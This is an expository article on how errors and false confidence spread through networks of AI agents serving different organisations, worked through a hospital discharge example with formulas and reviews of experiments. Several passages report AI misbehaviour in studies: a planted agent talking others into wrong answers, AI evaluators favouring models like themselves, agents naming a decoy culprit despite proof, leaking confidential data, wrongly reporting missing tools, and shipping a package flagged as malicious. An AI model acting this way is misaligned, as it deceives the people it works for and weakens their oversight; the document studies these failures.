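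The Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting agreement in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows, if the number of voters stays odd to avoid ties. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three agents is right about 90% of the time, among five about 94%, and among nine about 98%.

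These percentages include split votes. A two-to-one majority of independent agents is right only 80% of the time, because two opposing votes cancel out and leave one. That makes it exactly as reliable as a unanimous vote among copies, although the unanimous vote looks much more convincing.

Votes can be dependent even if the voters don't influence one another, because shared evidence can produce the same errors in people who have never met, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence assumption holds only if the truth is the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually the evidence every juror has seen, and for two of the three agents here, it is the regional score.

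A later version of the theorem allows for shared evidence that is sometimes misleading. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling is the share of cases in which the evidence leads voters toward the right answer, plus half the share in which it leads them toward neither answer. If the regional score misleads agents about one patient in ten and helps with the rest, a majority vote among agents that rely on it can't be right more than 90% of the time, even with a thousand agents.

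A simple formula expresses the loss as a number of sources. Give each agent 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, then take the average over n agents. As *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives, an average correlation of r between pairs of agents multiplies the variance of this average by 1 + (n − 1)r. The n agents therefore carry as much weight as this number of independent ones:

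effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose the hospital adds two more agents that also start from the regional score, making five sources, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6. They count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent sources. Fifty such agents would count as 1.64, and adding more could never raise the count above 1/r, or 1.67. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models that judged the same texts and found that they counted as about 2.2 independent ones.

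The effective number describes averages and can mislead someone looking at one unanimous result. If three agents are equally likely to be independent or copies of one another, the correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.5. One and a half independent agents would justify 89% confidence in a unanimous approval, but the direct calculation gave 86%.

### What to do when the correlation is unknown

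De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, asked what a decision maker should do if she understands each source separately but does not know how they are correlated. They looked for the rule with the best worst-case result across all possible correlations. If there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, that rule is to follow the best source and ignore the others.

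In their example, a health agency decides whether to treat patients who have either Covid or flu, with each equally likely. Treatment benefits a Covid patient by 30 and harms a flu patient by 20. Among Covid patients, 90% have a cough and 50% have a fever, while among flu patients, 50% have a cough and 90% have a fever. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating everyone who coughs yields an average of 8.5 whatever the correlation, and treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5. No rule that combines the symptoms guarantees more than 8.5.

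Using several sources makes sense again when the decision has several parts. De Oliveira and colleagues add a second treatment, which helps flu patients and harms Covid patients by the same amounts. The agency can now guarantee 17 by using the cough to decide on the Covid treatment and the fever to decide on the flu treatment. Using either symptom alone guarantees 15. For the coordinator, this supports relying on the insurer's agent about cover and the clinic's agent about beds, without counting either as a second opinion on the patient's health.

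The rule is very cautious, though. If three agents are independent, a coordinator who listens to only one of them gets 80% accuracy instead of 90%. That may be too much accuracy to lose if she has some evidence that the agents use different data.

### A chain of mostly reliable steps

In the original discharge case, the agents answer different questions, and the advice depends on five steps: the staffing forecast, the bed report, the coverage decision, the risk estimate and the final combination. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, failures are independent, and nobody repairs them, then all five steps succeed about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

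Even if every principal truthfully reported that each of its steps works 95% of the time, nearly one recommendation in four would still contain a fault. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99% of the time. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a similar problem in agent systems, where a failure may be spread over a series of decisions that each looked reasonable at the time.

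Correlated failures make a chain more reliable, though they usually make a vote less reliable. If all five steps fail on the same patients, 95% of recommendations are free of faults. If they always fail on different patients, only 75% are. Independent failures give 77%, which is close to the worst case for a chain, whereas a vote does much better with independent voters than with voters who copy each other. The 77% is the chance that nothing went wrong, but the advice can still be right when something did. For example, the clinic's agent may report three free beds when there are two, and the patient needs only one.

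If a single check at the end catches half of the faulty recommendations and somebody corrects them, the success rate rises from 77% to about 89%. If instead a check after each step catches and repairs half of that step's faults, the rate rises to 88%, so on these assumptions it hardly matters where the checks are.

Mistakenly "correcting" results that were right matters much more. The check at the end does more good than harm as long as it spoils fewer than about 15% of the good recommendations. A check after a single step has to spoil fewer than 2.6% of good results, because 95% of the results it receives are already right. A mediocre checker could therefore help at the end of the chain but do harm in the middle.

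A check also has to use information the earlier step lacked. A second agent that rereads the same staffing forecast will catch few of its errors. Foster points to the "end-to-end" argument from network engineering that the middle of a network cannot guarantee everything an application needs, so the application must do its own checks. The coordinator's call to the clinic about the night shift is an end-to-end check.

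If the reviewer catches a fault but can only refuse the transfer, she can prevent a mistake but can't correct the advice, so the patient is safer but still has no plan for Thursday.

### Following the agents in front

A long series of approvals can contain very little information even if every agent has its own evidence and reasons perfectly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who choose one after another and see what their predecessors decided, but not why. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow their predecessors regardless of their own evidence.

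In an example with ten agents in such a line, each agent decides whether to approve the transfer. Each has separate evidence that is right 80% of the time, and the prior odds are even.

1. The first agent follows its evidence.
2. If the second agent's evidence agrees with the first agent's decision, it decides the same way. If not, the two pieces of evidence balance and it decides at random.
3. If the first two agents approved, the third approves whatever its own evidence, because two approvals outweigh one piece of contrary evidence.
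4. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third agent's decision, so it is in the same position and also approves, as does everyone after it.

The coordinator sees ten approvals. If they were independent, the odds that the patient is fit would be more than a million to one. But once the first two agents have approved, the other eight approve automatically, so she learns only from the first two decisions. Two initial approvals occur for 72% of fit patients and 12% of unfit ones, so the odds that the patient is fit are six to one, a probability of about 86%. Bikhchandani and colleagues' model implies that a very long line of agents settles on the wrong answer about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one agent working alone.

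If each agent could see its predecessors' evidence, contrary evidence would accumulate and eventually change the decision. This does not happen when agents pass on only their decisions. Experiments such as those in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) can test whether agents built on language models behave like the reasoners in this theory.

Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. Suppose the ward nurse is right about fitness 90% of the time, her judgement is independent of the agents' evidence, and she thinks the patient is unfit. Her opinion lowers the odds that the patient is fit from six to one to six to nine, a probability of 40%, so she should outweigh ten agents. A coordinator who believed the odds were a million to one would have ignored her.

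### Counting one observation twice

Engineers meet a similar problem when they combine measurements from several sensors or robots. Suppose the hospital's agent and the insurer's agent both use the regional authority's estimate that the patient will need 12 days of rehabilitation, with a standard deviation of 4 days. Each agent's estimate then has a variance of 4², or 16.

The standard method for independent estimates adds up their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. Here this gives a combined variance of 8, so the margin shrinks from 4 days to 2.8, although nobody has learned anything more about the patient. *State Estimation* (2026) demonstrates the same error by combining an estimate with its own copy, and also considers two parties that keep sending each other their updated estimates. If the hospital's and the insurer's agents did this, the margin would fall to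 1.4 days after four messages.

*Agent-Encapsulated Bayesian Networks and the Rumor Problem* (Langevin, Valtorta and Bloemeke, 2010) calls this potential double counting a "rumor". It can arise among agents that exchange only probabilities, because a probability doesn't show which observations it is based on. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends sending only the new information where possible, so that the receiver doesn't count the old information again. The insurer's agent would then report what the claims history adds to the regional score, instead of a new total that includes that score. Alternatively, the participants could keep track of all the information they share, but *Decentralized Data Fusion* (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues) calls this cumbersome and sometimes impossible.

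Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, avoids the need to know what the sources share. It takes a weighted average of the precisions instead of adding them. For two estimates with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P is

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

where the weight w is between 0 and 1. The same weights apply to the estimates themselves, each multiplied by its precision. If each input has an honest margin, the combined margin is never too narrow, whatever the correlation.

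With two variances of 16, the combined variance is 16 for any w, so the margin stays at 4 days. If the insurer's estimate had a variance of 25 instead, the smallest combined variance would still be 16, with all the weight on the hospital's estimate. For a single number, then, covariance intersection gives the same advice as de Oliveira and colleagues' rule, which is to use the best source. Combining sources can help when they are good at different things. Suppose two agents estimate two quantities, and each agent has a variance of 1 on its own speciality and 16 on the other agent's. Equal weights give a variance of about 1.9 on both quantities.

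The drawback is lost precision. If the two 12-day estimates had come from independent evidence, the correct margin would have been 2.8 days, but the hospital would still be planning for 4. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* that the bound is not tight. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) treats this gap as a reason to measure the correlation where possible.

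The method also needs inputs that include a margin of error. If the clinic's agent drops the condition about the night shift, the input is already overconfident, and covariance intersection will pass that overconfidence on. The coordinator can't apply the method to "transfer on Thursday", which has no margin, so the agents would have to apply it at each handoff.

### How many reviewers would it take?

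Suppose a regional discharge desk receives 40 recommendations an hour, and a reviewer needs 6 minutes to read each one and look at the patient's notes. That is 240 minutes of work an hour, so the desk needs 4 reviewers. If reviewers also trace every handoff, at 3 minutes each, and the average recommendation involves four handoffs, tracing adds another 12 minutes. Each recommendation then takes an average of 18 minutes, and the desk needs 12 reviewers.

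Those numbers are for reviewers who never pause and work that arrives evenly. Four fully occupied reviewers would fall behind whenever several recommendations arrived together. Adding a fifth would cut the average wait to about 3 minutes, if arrivals are random and review times vary as they do in textbook queueing models.

Few hospitals could pay for twelve reviewers, so most would have to choose which recommendations to trace. If the desk traces a fraction f of its recommendations, it needs 4 + 8f reviewers, so tracing a quarter of them takes 6. Foster regards human attention as a scarce resource to allocate, and he wants explicit rules for when an agent should stop and ask a person.

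An obvious rule is to trace a recommendation only when the agents disagree. Using the three agents that are each right 80% of the time, the effect of this rule depends heavily on how their errors are related:

| How the agents' errors are related | Recommendations traced per hour | Reviewers needed | Unanimous but wrong, so not traced, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19.2 | 7.8 | 0.3 |
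| Even chance that they are independent or copies | 9.6 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| All copy one source | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The rule creates the least work when the agents are copies of one another, which is also when it is useless. Copies never disagree, so the desk would run smoothly with four reviewers while eight wrong recommendations an hour went untraced, and only the 6-minute reading could stop them. A manager who judged the system by its workload would prefer the copies. In practice, too, agreement isn't always a safe reason to skip a case. Kohli found that when nine models were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent models that all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

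Tracing a random tenth of the unanimous cases would require at most 0.8 of an additional reviewer. It would find only a tenth of the shared errors, but the hospital would learn that they exist.

The desk could also select cases by what is at stake. If a failed transfer takes up ten hours of staff time, spending 12 minutes on tracing saves time on average whenever it has more than a 2% chance of preventing one. Counting harm to the patient would lower that threshold. However, the desk would have to estimate how likely tracing is to find something, and that depends on the same correlations and error rates that the coordinator can't see.

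### What the advice alone cannot reveal

The line "transfer on Thursday" looks the same whether three independent agents support it or three copies of one agent do, and the reviewer can't tell which by reading it more carefully. She also can't recover how many steps produced the advice, how often each step errs, or what margin of error an earlier agent attached to its result. In a cascade, she can't tell which approvals reflect an agent's own evidence.

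A provenance record can reveal some of this, such as the number of steps and the names of shared sources, but not the correlation. De Oliveira and colleagues show that any pattern of correlation between sources could arise from a common origin. If the hospital discovers that two agents use the regional score, it therefore has reason to suspect correlated errors, but it can't tell from this whether r is 0.1 or 0.9.

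Past outcomes can help more. Suppose all three agents approved fifty patients and the hospital then moved them. Under the assumptions of the first example, fewer than one of these patients should turn out to have been unfit if the agents are independent, and about ten if they are copies. The hospital could make this comparison without examining how any agent works, provided it records each agent's answer separately and follows up the patients. But if the coordinator had already stopped some of the worst transfers, the count of unfit patients would be too low. And once the supplier or the insurer replaces its model, the old cases are weaker evidence about the new network.

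Some information is lost even if every recommendation is sound given what its agent knows. Suppose the hospital's agent has noted that the patient needs oxygen at night, and the clinic's agent has noted that its night staff can't give oxygen. Neither fact alone rules out Thursday, so both agents recommend it, but the two facts together rule it out. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that this loss can occur when there are three or more possible states of the world. In one of their examples, both sources recommend the same action whatever they observe, so their recommendations contain no information, even though their combined observations identify the true state exactly.

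Most of these models assume that agents report honestly, although the insurer has a financial interest in shorter care. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2024) studies a decision maker who sees only how many experts gave each answer, when some experts may answer in whatever way does the most damage. The simple models also assume that an agent is equally accurate for every fit patient, but a real agent may do well with routine hip operations and badly with patients who also have dementia.

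Formal models can also make communication between agents look worse than it is. Agents that share evidence lose independence, but each may become more accurate. A majority of three independent agents that are each right 80% of the time is right 89.6% of the time. If sharing evidence made each agent right 92% of the time, a hospital using them would be better off even if all three then made exactly the same mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that an agent that explains a correct step gives the others an argument they can check.

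Finally, the coordinator in these models calculates correctly and has time to do so. People may respond to three matching answers in a way quite different from what a formula would prescribe.

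## Experiments on how errors pass between agents

The formulas take as given how often an agent repeats another's error, how often it catches one, and how similar the agents' mistakes are. Researchers have tried to measure these quantities by running groups of agents, mostly on tasks with known answers, without human reviewers. In most of these experiments, one team chose every model and could read every message. Reid and colleagues would call this singular governance, which the four principals in the discharge case lack.

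### How groups of agents fail

A much-used list of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied seven popular frameworks, which are software packages for making several agents work together. The tasks were coding, mathematics and general assistance, and Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. From 150 transcripts they derived 14 failure modes in three categories:

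- System design issues, such as an agent that disobeys its task or its role.
- Inter-agent misalignment, such as an agent that withholds information, ignores another agent's input or fails to ask for clarification.
- Task verification, which covers missing or faulty checks and runs that stop too early.

In an early version of the taxonomy, misalignment between agents made up 36.9% of the failures, system design 41.8% and verification 21.3%, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *Maat* (2026) notes that these shares changed in a later revision. The published version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* extends the data to more than 1,600 transcripts, most of which a language model must have labelled, since people analysed only 150 in depth. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate that misalignment between agents accounts for one failure in three. Because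 this is a share of failures, a hospital can't use it to estimate how often a network will fail. The category also includes agents that drift away from the task, so not all of these failures are bad handoffs.

Faulty checking may matter more than its share suggests. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents and compared failed runs with successful ones. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, an agent wrongly approved a result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of this gap follows almost by definition, since a run that ends in a wrong answer often includes a check that let it through. Because half of the successful runs with GPT-OSS-120B also contained a faulty check, an auditor who finds one in a log can't assume it caused a bad outcome.

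*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that the three categories correspond to three places for a check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the joint result. An organisation that runs every agent can put a check in all three. The hospital can write instructions only for its own agent, and it needs the insurer's and the clinic's consent to change the handoffs.

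### Which arrangements contain errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent group. Their six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. In total, they tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

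In the independent arrangement, agents work separately and a last step joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, a lead agent assigns the work and cross-checks the results. In the decentralised arrangement, agents debate with one another. The hybrid arrangement adds direct messages between agents to the centralised one.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Trace-level error amplification | Rate of omitted context | Rate of coordination failures |
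|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% | none possible |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 24.1% | 0% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | not reported | 12.4% |

The amplification column estimates, from the text that the agents generated, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for independent agents therefore doesn't mean that they produced 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent groups failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised groups failed 53.7%, practically the same as single agents. Kim and colleagues put the ratio for failed tasks at about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they allowed for other features of each arrangement, such as its efficiency, amplification measured this way had no significant effect on success.

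The figures on omitted context are better evidence for having a lead agent. An agent omits context when it fails to use a fact that somebody established earlier, as when "one bed, if the night shift fills" becomes "one bed". Lead agents brought the omission rate down to 8.3%, while independent groups did no better than most single agents. But adding more channels made agents misread messages or fall out of sync far more often in hybrid groups, where they could message both the lead agent and each other.

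Whether a group helps depends on the task. In financial analysis, centralised groups completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, because different agents could look into regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, single agents completed 56.8%, centralised groups 28.2% and independent groups 17.0%. Across all the experiments, groups did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. In the discharge case, some work can be done in parallel and some can't. The insurer's agent can work out cover without information about beds, but the clinic's agent can't check whether it has a suitable bed until it has details of the care the patient needs at night.

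The study's most robust result is that extra agents add little once a single agent succeeds on more than roughly 45% of tasks. The evidence comparing individual models is much weaker. For software repair and command-line work, the study tested each combination on only 20 tasks, so the typical margin of error is 20 percentage points either way.

The discharge network's structure resembles the centralised arrangement, since the hospital's risk agent collects and combines the other results. But the lead agents in the experiment cross-checked the other agents' reasoning steps, whereas the insurer's agent sends only a conclusion. Because the hospital has so little to check, it may get results closer to those of the independent groups.

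*From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of networks with a hub. It treats errors like an infection that passes between connected agents with strength β and that agents shake off at rate δ. Early on, errors spread if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of connections, measures how densely the agents are connected. For four agents that all exchange messages, ρ(A) is 3. For a lead agent that exchanges messages with three others, it is about 1.7. If β is 0.1, the fully connected agents must correct more than 30% of errors in each round to stop the spread, while the group with the lead agent must correct more than 17%. The model's curves closely followed the growth of errors in runs with language models, where errors filled hub and highly connected networks fastest.

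The two studies' results probably differ because their hubs do different things. A lead agent that checks results can stop an error, but one that just repeats them passes the error to every other agent. In the discharge case, results only travel forward, so ρ(A) is 0 and an error cannot keep multiplying, though it can still reach every agent downstream. If the hospital's agent started sending its risk estimate back to the insurer's agent, the network would contain a loop and errors could multiply.

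### How doubt disappears at a handoff

A receiving agent is more likely to check a result if it is told that the sender was unsure. According to *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, this information is lost because many different internal states lead to the same clean output.

In its example, an agent has to choose one of three search queries. It may favour one with a probability of 95%, or it may be almost undecided, with probabilities of 36%, 34% and 30%. In both cases it sends the same query. The next agent receives the query without the probabilities and can't work out which case produced it, because any test of the query alone must give the same result in both. It may notice that the query is badly worded or that the search returned little, but that would be a new estimate of the risk and wouldn't recover the first agent's uncertainty.

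The paper tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that had to search the web to answer 600 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several places. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers counted it as uncertain if its answers scattered over many meanings. They then trained a predictor to identify the uncertain cases from what the model handed over. They measured the predictor's performance by AUROC, the probability that it ranks an uncertain case above a certain one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

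| What the agent hands over | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and a signal from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The score added surprisingly little, according to the paper, because a single number merges different sources of doubt that call for different responses. The next agent should ask for clarification if the question is ambiguous, search again if the search found too little, and verify the sources if they conflict. Suppose the clinic's agent reports the Thursday bed with 70% confidence. The coordinator would phone the clinic if the doubt concerned the night shift, and the ward if it concerned how much care the patient needs, but she can't tell from the number which one to call.

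The questions' official difficulty labels did not help predict the model's uncertainty either. The model was highly uncertain on 78% of easy questions, 82% of medium ones and 77% of hard ones. An organisation that checked only the cases that look difficult would miss most of the fragile answers in this experiment.

These results have important limits. If the researchers used the same definition of uncertainty throughout, a predictor that always answered "uncertain" would be right about 79% of the time, so the accuracy column is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also deliberately chose a small model, since a stronger one might be uncertain too rarely to study. Most importantly, they measured whether the model's answers varied, not whether they were wrong. If the regional risk score is too low for a patient, the hospital's agent could give the same wrong estimate 20 times out of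 20, and there would be no uncertainty to pass on to other agents.

### A proposed remedy

In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, try to preserve the doubt and also update it. With each handoff, the sending agent passes on a list of candidate answers. Each candidate has a weight for how well supported it is and a set of numbers from the model's hidden states, the internal values it computes while generating text. When new evidence arrives, a small trained component revises the weights. In the simplest form, it multiplies each weight by exp(s), where s is positive if the evidence favours that candidate and negative if it counts against it, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

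For example, suppose the clinic's agent gives Thursday a weight of 0.5, Friday 0.3 and everything else 0.2. The clinic then learns that a night nurse is ill, which gives s = −1 for Thursday, 0.5 for Friday and 0 for the rest. The new weights are about 0.21, 0.56 and 0.23, so the advice changes to Friday. An agent that had received only "Thursday" would have had to start again.

Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on yes/no questions, mathematics and HotpotQA. One agent formed its candidates from private evidence, and another received the handoff and then saw further public evidence. LProp gave better answers and better warnings of error than four existing methods for tracking uncertainty in all eight combinations of model and task set. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Qwen3-8B had an answer score of 0.831 with LProp and 0.787 with the next best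 method. After the researchers discarded the 30% of answers that each method considered riskiest, 92% of the rest were correct with LProp and at most 82% with the others. LProp also used the least text, because agents didn't have to write out or reread long explanations.

This looks promising inside one organisation that runs open models, although nobody outside the group appears to have replicated it yet. It is much harder between organisations. The insurer would have to give the hospital access to its model's internal values, and the hospital would need a component trained to read them, probably retrained whenever the insurer changed the model. Those values might also carry patient information that the insurer has no authority to share, in a form that nobody can inspect. The list of candidates stays the same across handoffs, apart from a catch-all for everything else. If the coverage agent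 has removed home nursing, later evidence can lower the weight of the clinic but can't restore home nursing by name.

The written description came second in the handoff experiment. Unlike hidden states, it works between any two agents, and the coordinator can read it. It loses some of the signal, but it is probably the best of the tested options for a network like hers.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

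Doubt cannot serve as a warning when several agents are confidently wrong about the same patient. Kohli's nine language models carried about as much weight as two independent ones, which gives one indication of how common this may be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, published by Elliot Kim and others in 2025, compares more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

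Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. A hospital that requires its partners to use different suppliers may therefore get less independent opinions than it hopes. Better models make fewer mistakes, so the network may well improve, but the mistakes that remain are more likely to be unanimous.

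The same problem affects AI evaluators, which are models that grade other models' output. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlap. They found that evaluators gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. Earlier research had already shown that models favour their own output. If the hospital added an agent to check the risk estimate, and that agent was prone to the same mistakes as the risk agent, it would tend to approve the estimates that most need checking.

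An organisation that mixes models to get diversity may have to give up some accuracy. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed groups on the web-research tasks. Centralised mixed groups did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than groups made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. These experiments measured success on the task, so they don't show whether the mixed groups were better at exposing shared errors.

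Agents can also start with different views and give them up during discussion. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), Alfonso Amayuelas and colleagues had groups of language models debate multiple-choice questions and told one member to argue for a wrong answer. That one persuasive agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the models and the questions, whereas the independent reviewers in the jury theorem would have outvoted it.

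The result applies more to hostile participants than to honest mistakes, because the agent had instructions to mislead. The models are also two years old, and newer ones may be harder to talk out of a correct answer, or better at talking others out of one. But a counterparty's agent may well have a reason to argue for one answer, as the insurer's does for lighter care, and it can do damage without anyone gaining access to another organisation's system.

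Honest agents can suppress a correct minority too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In both cases, the agents would have appeared to agree to a person who saw only the final forecast. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

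### Agents that work for different principals

The most direct evidence on networks with several principals comes from Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* They ran more than 2,500 tests in 488 scenarios, from lawyers assembling a joint document to buyers and sellers negotiating a contract. Each agent had its own sealed environment with private documents, tools and credentials, and could communicate with the others only by message. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6.

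In all these runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they accepted what others reported about documents, systems and stock. For example, one agent filed a report citing four news outlets with no contradictions among them, although it had only seen text that another agent quoted. In another run, an agent wrongly reported that it had no web access because its browser was switched off and it overlooked another tool that would have worked. The others accepted this, and no agent tried again.

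Whether agents asked each other for information depended mainly on the wording of the task. The lead agent usually contacted the agent that held a missing document if the instructions named that agent. Otherwise, lead agents often contacted nobody, even when they had a directory of the other agents. One reported that an expert's statement had not been provided, although an agent it had never contacted had the statement. On this evidence, agents might never connect a hospital's note that a patient needs oxygen at night with a clinic's note that its staff can't give it, unless someone had written an instruction to ask.

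Agents often noticed a contradiction without preventing the error. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim to be out of stock for 18 days conflicted with a warehouse record showing units available, but it still gave up the purchase. In a software release, one agent marked a package as malicious and told the others to block it, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it.

Agents that represent different interests can fail in ways that a single organisation would rarely see. Some agents with private instructions to conceal who was behind a security breach named a decoy in the official record, even after another agent had sent them proof of the real attacker. In a dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement. It passed all ten checks on the outcome, so someone reviewing only the settlement would have had no reason to object. But the supplier's agent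 had revealed confidential information about the cause of the fault, and it scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct.

The scenarios were simulations, and Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on other AI agents to label the transcripts, so they may have missed some failures or some checks. They also ran each company's models in different surrounding software, so the effect of the model cannot be separated from that of the software. For these reasons, they claim only that the failures occur and give no rates.

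Even so, these runs suggest that the failures seen in single-organisation experiments also occur between organisations. Agents built on 2026 models still passed on unchecked claims, as older agents did in the taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues, and the consequences are worse when the other agent has a motive to mislead. The remedies are harder to apply between organisations, because having a lead agent cross-check reasoning or including hidden states in a handoff requires access that a counterparty has little reason to give.

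Agents in these runs did carry out checks when the procedure required them. In one scenario, an automatic comparison failed a release because two results differed by too much, so the check didn't depend on an agent becoming suspicious. The regional agreement could similarly require the hospital's agent to reject any message about a free bed that doesn't state whether the night shift is confirmed. The clinic's agent could still report the shift's status wrongly, but it could no longer leave it out unnoticed.

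## How agents are admitted, and what tests of admission show

A hospital can require every bed report to state whether the night shift is confirmed, but the rule only helps if the hospital can tell whose agent sent the report and can refuse reports that break the rule. Both depend on how agents are admitted to the network, which the hospital's technical and legal staff dealt with months before the coordinator opened the patient's file.

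A network with a thorough admission process would tie each agent to a principal, find out what the agent is for, limit what it may do and check how well it performed in tests. The network would then list the agent in a registry that other participants can consult, and keep some way of removing it. Organisations already do something similar when they take on a supplier or give a new employee a login. Specifications now exist for parts of the process, and those for logins are much more developed than those for tests.

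### Establishing who answers for an agent

When the hospital receives a message with the clinic's bed numbers, it needs to know that the clinic's agent sent the message and that the clinic is responsible for it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, describes two checks. A service must authenticate the agent's software, and it must authenticate the user behind the agent and record what that user has delegated.

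Agents often act in ways that the other side can't tell from their users' own actions. South wants agents to prove that they are acting on someone's behalf and within set limits. If the hospital's risk agent used the coordinator's login to query the clinic, the clinic's records would show the enquiry as hers. After a bad transfer, that record could count against her, even if she never knew about the enquiry.

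Reid and colleagues describe other ways to lose the link between an agent and its principal. Several principals may share one account, or an agent may serve many people without recording whom it served on each task. The technology to prevent this within one organisation is mature. The organisation gives every agent its own account in the system that manages staff logins, and it names a person accountable for the agent.

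Agents that use outside services are harder to identify. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic in November 2024, is the leading way to connect agents to tools and data. Its original design had no authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password. For a time they also relied on a method that let any agent register itself with a service and receive credentials. South criticises this method because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients. Such an agent has a valid login, but the service doesn't know who is responsible for it. In a version of the protocol from November 2025, the preferred method is for the agent's software to identify itself by a web address that its developer controls.

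*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes a fuller description, with separate terms for the organisation that provides an agent, the model it runs on and the particular running copy. If the clinic's agent presented all three, the hospital could see that it used the same model as the hospital's own agent, or that the model had changed last week. Knowing that the two agents shared a model would be useful because models from the same company tend to make similar mistakes.

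But even a perfect identity check shows only whom to call about a wrong bed report, and doesn't make the report more likely to be right.

### What an agent declares about itself

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025 and later handed to the Linux Foundation, gives agents from different organisations a common way to exchange tasks. Each agent has an "agent card", a short machine-readable file that lists the agent's name, provider, web address and skills, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how to authenticate. The provider can sign the card so that others can detect any alteration. The clinic's card might list one skill, reporting free rehabilitation beds by date.

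Because the clinic writes the card itself, the card is no evidence that the clinic's agent counts beds correctly. The hospital can still reject an agent whose card lists skills the network doesn't need.

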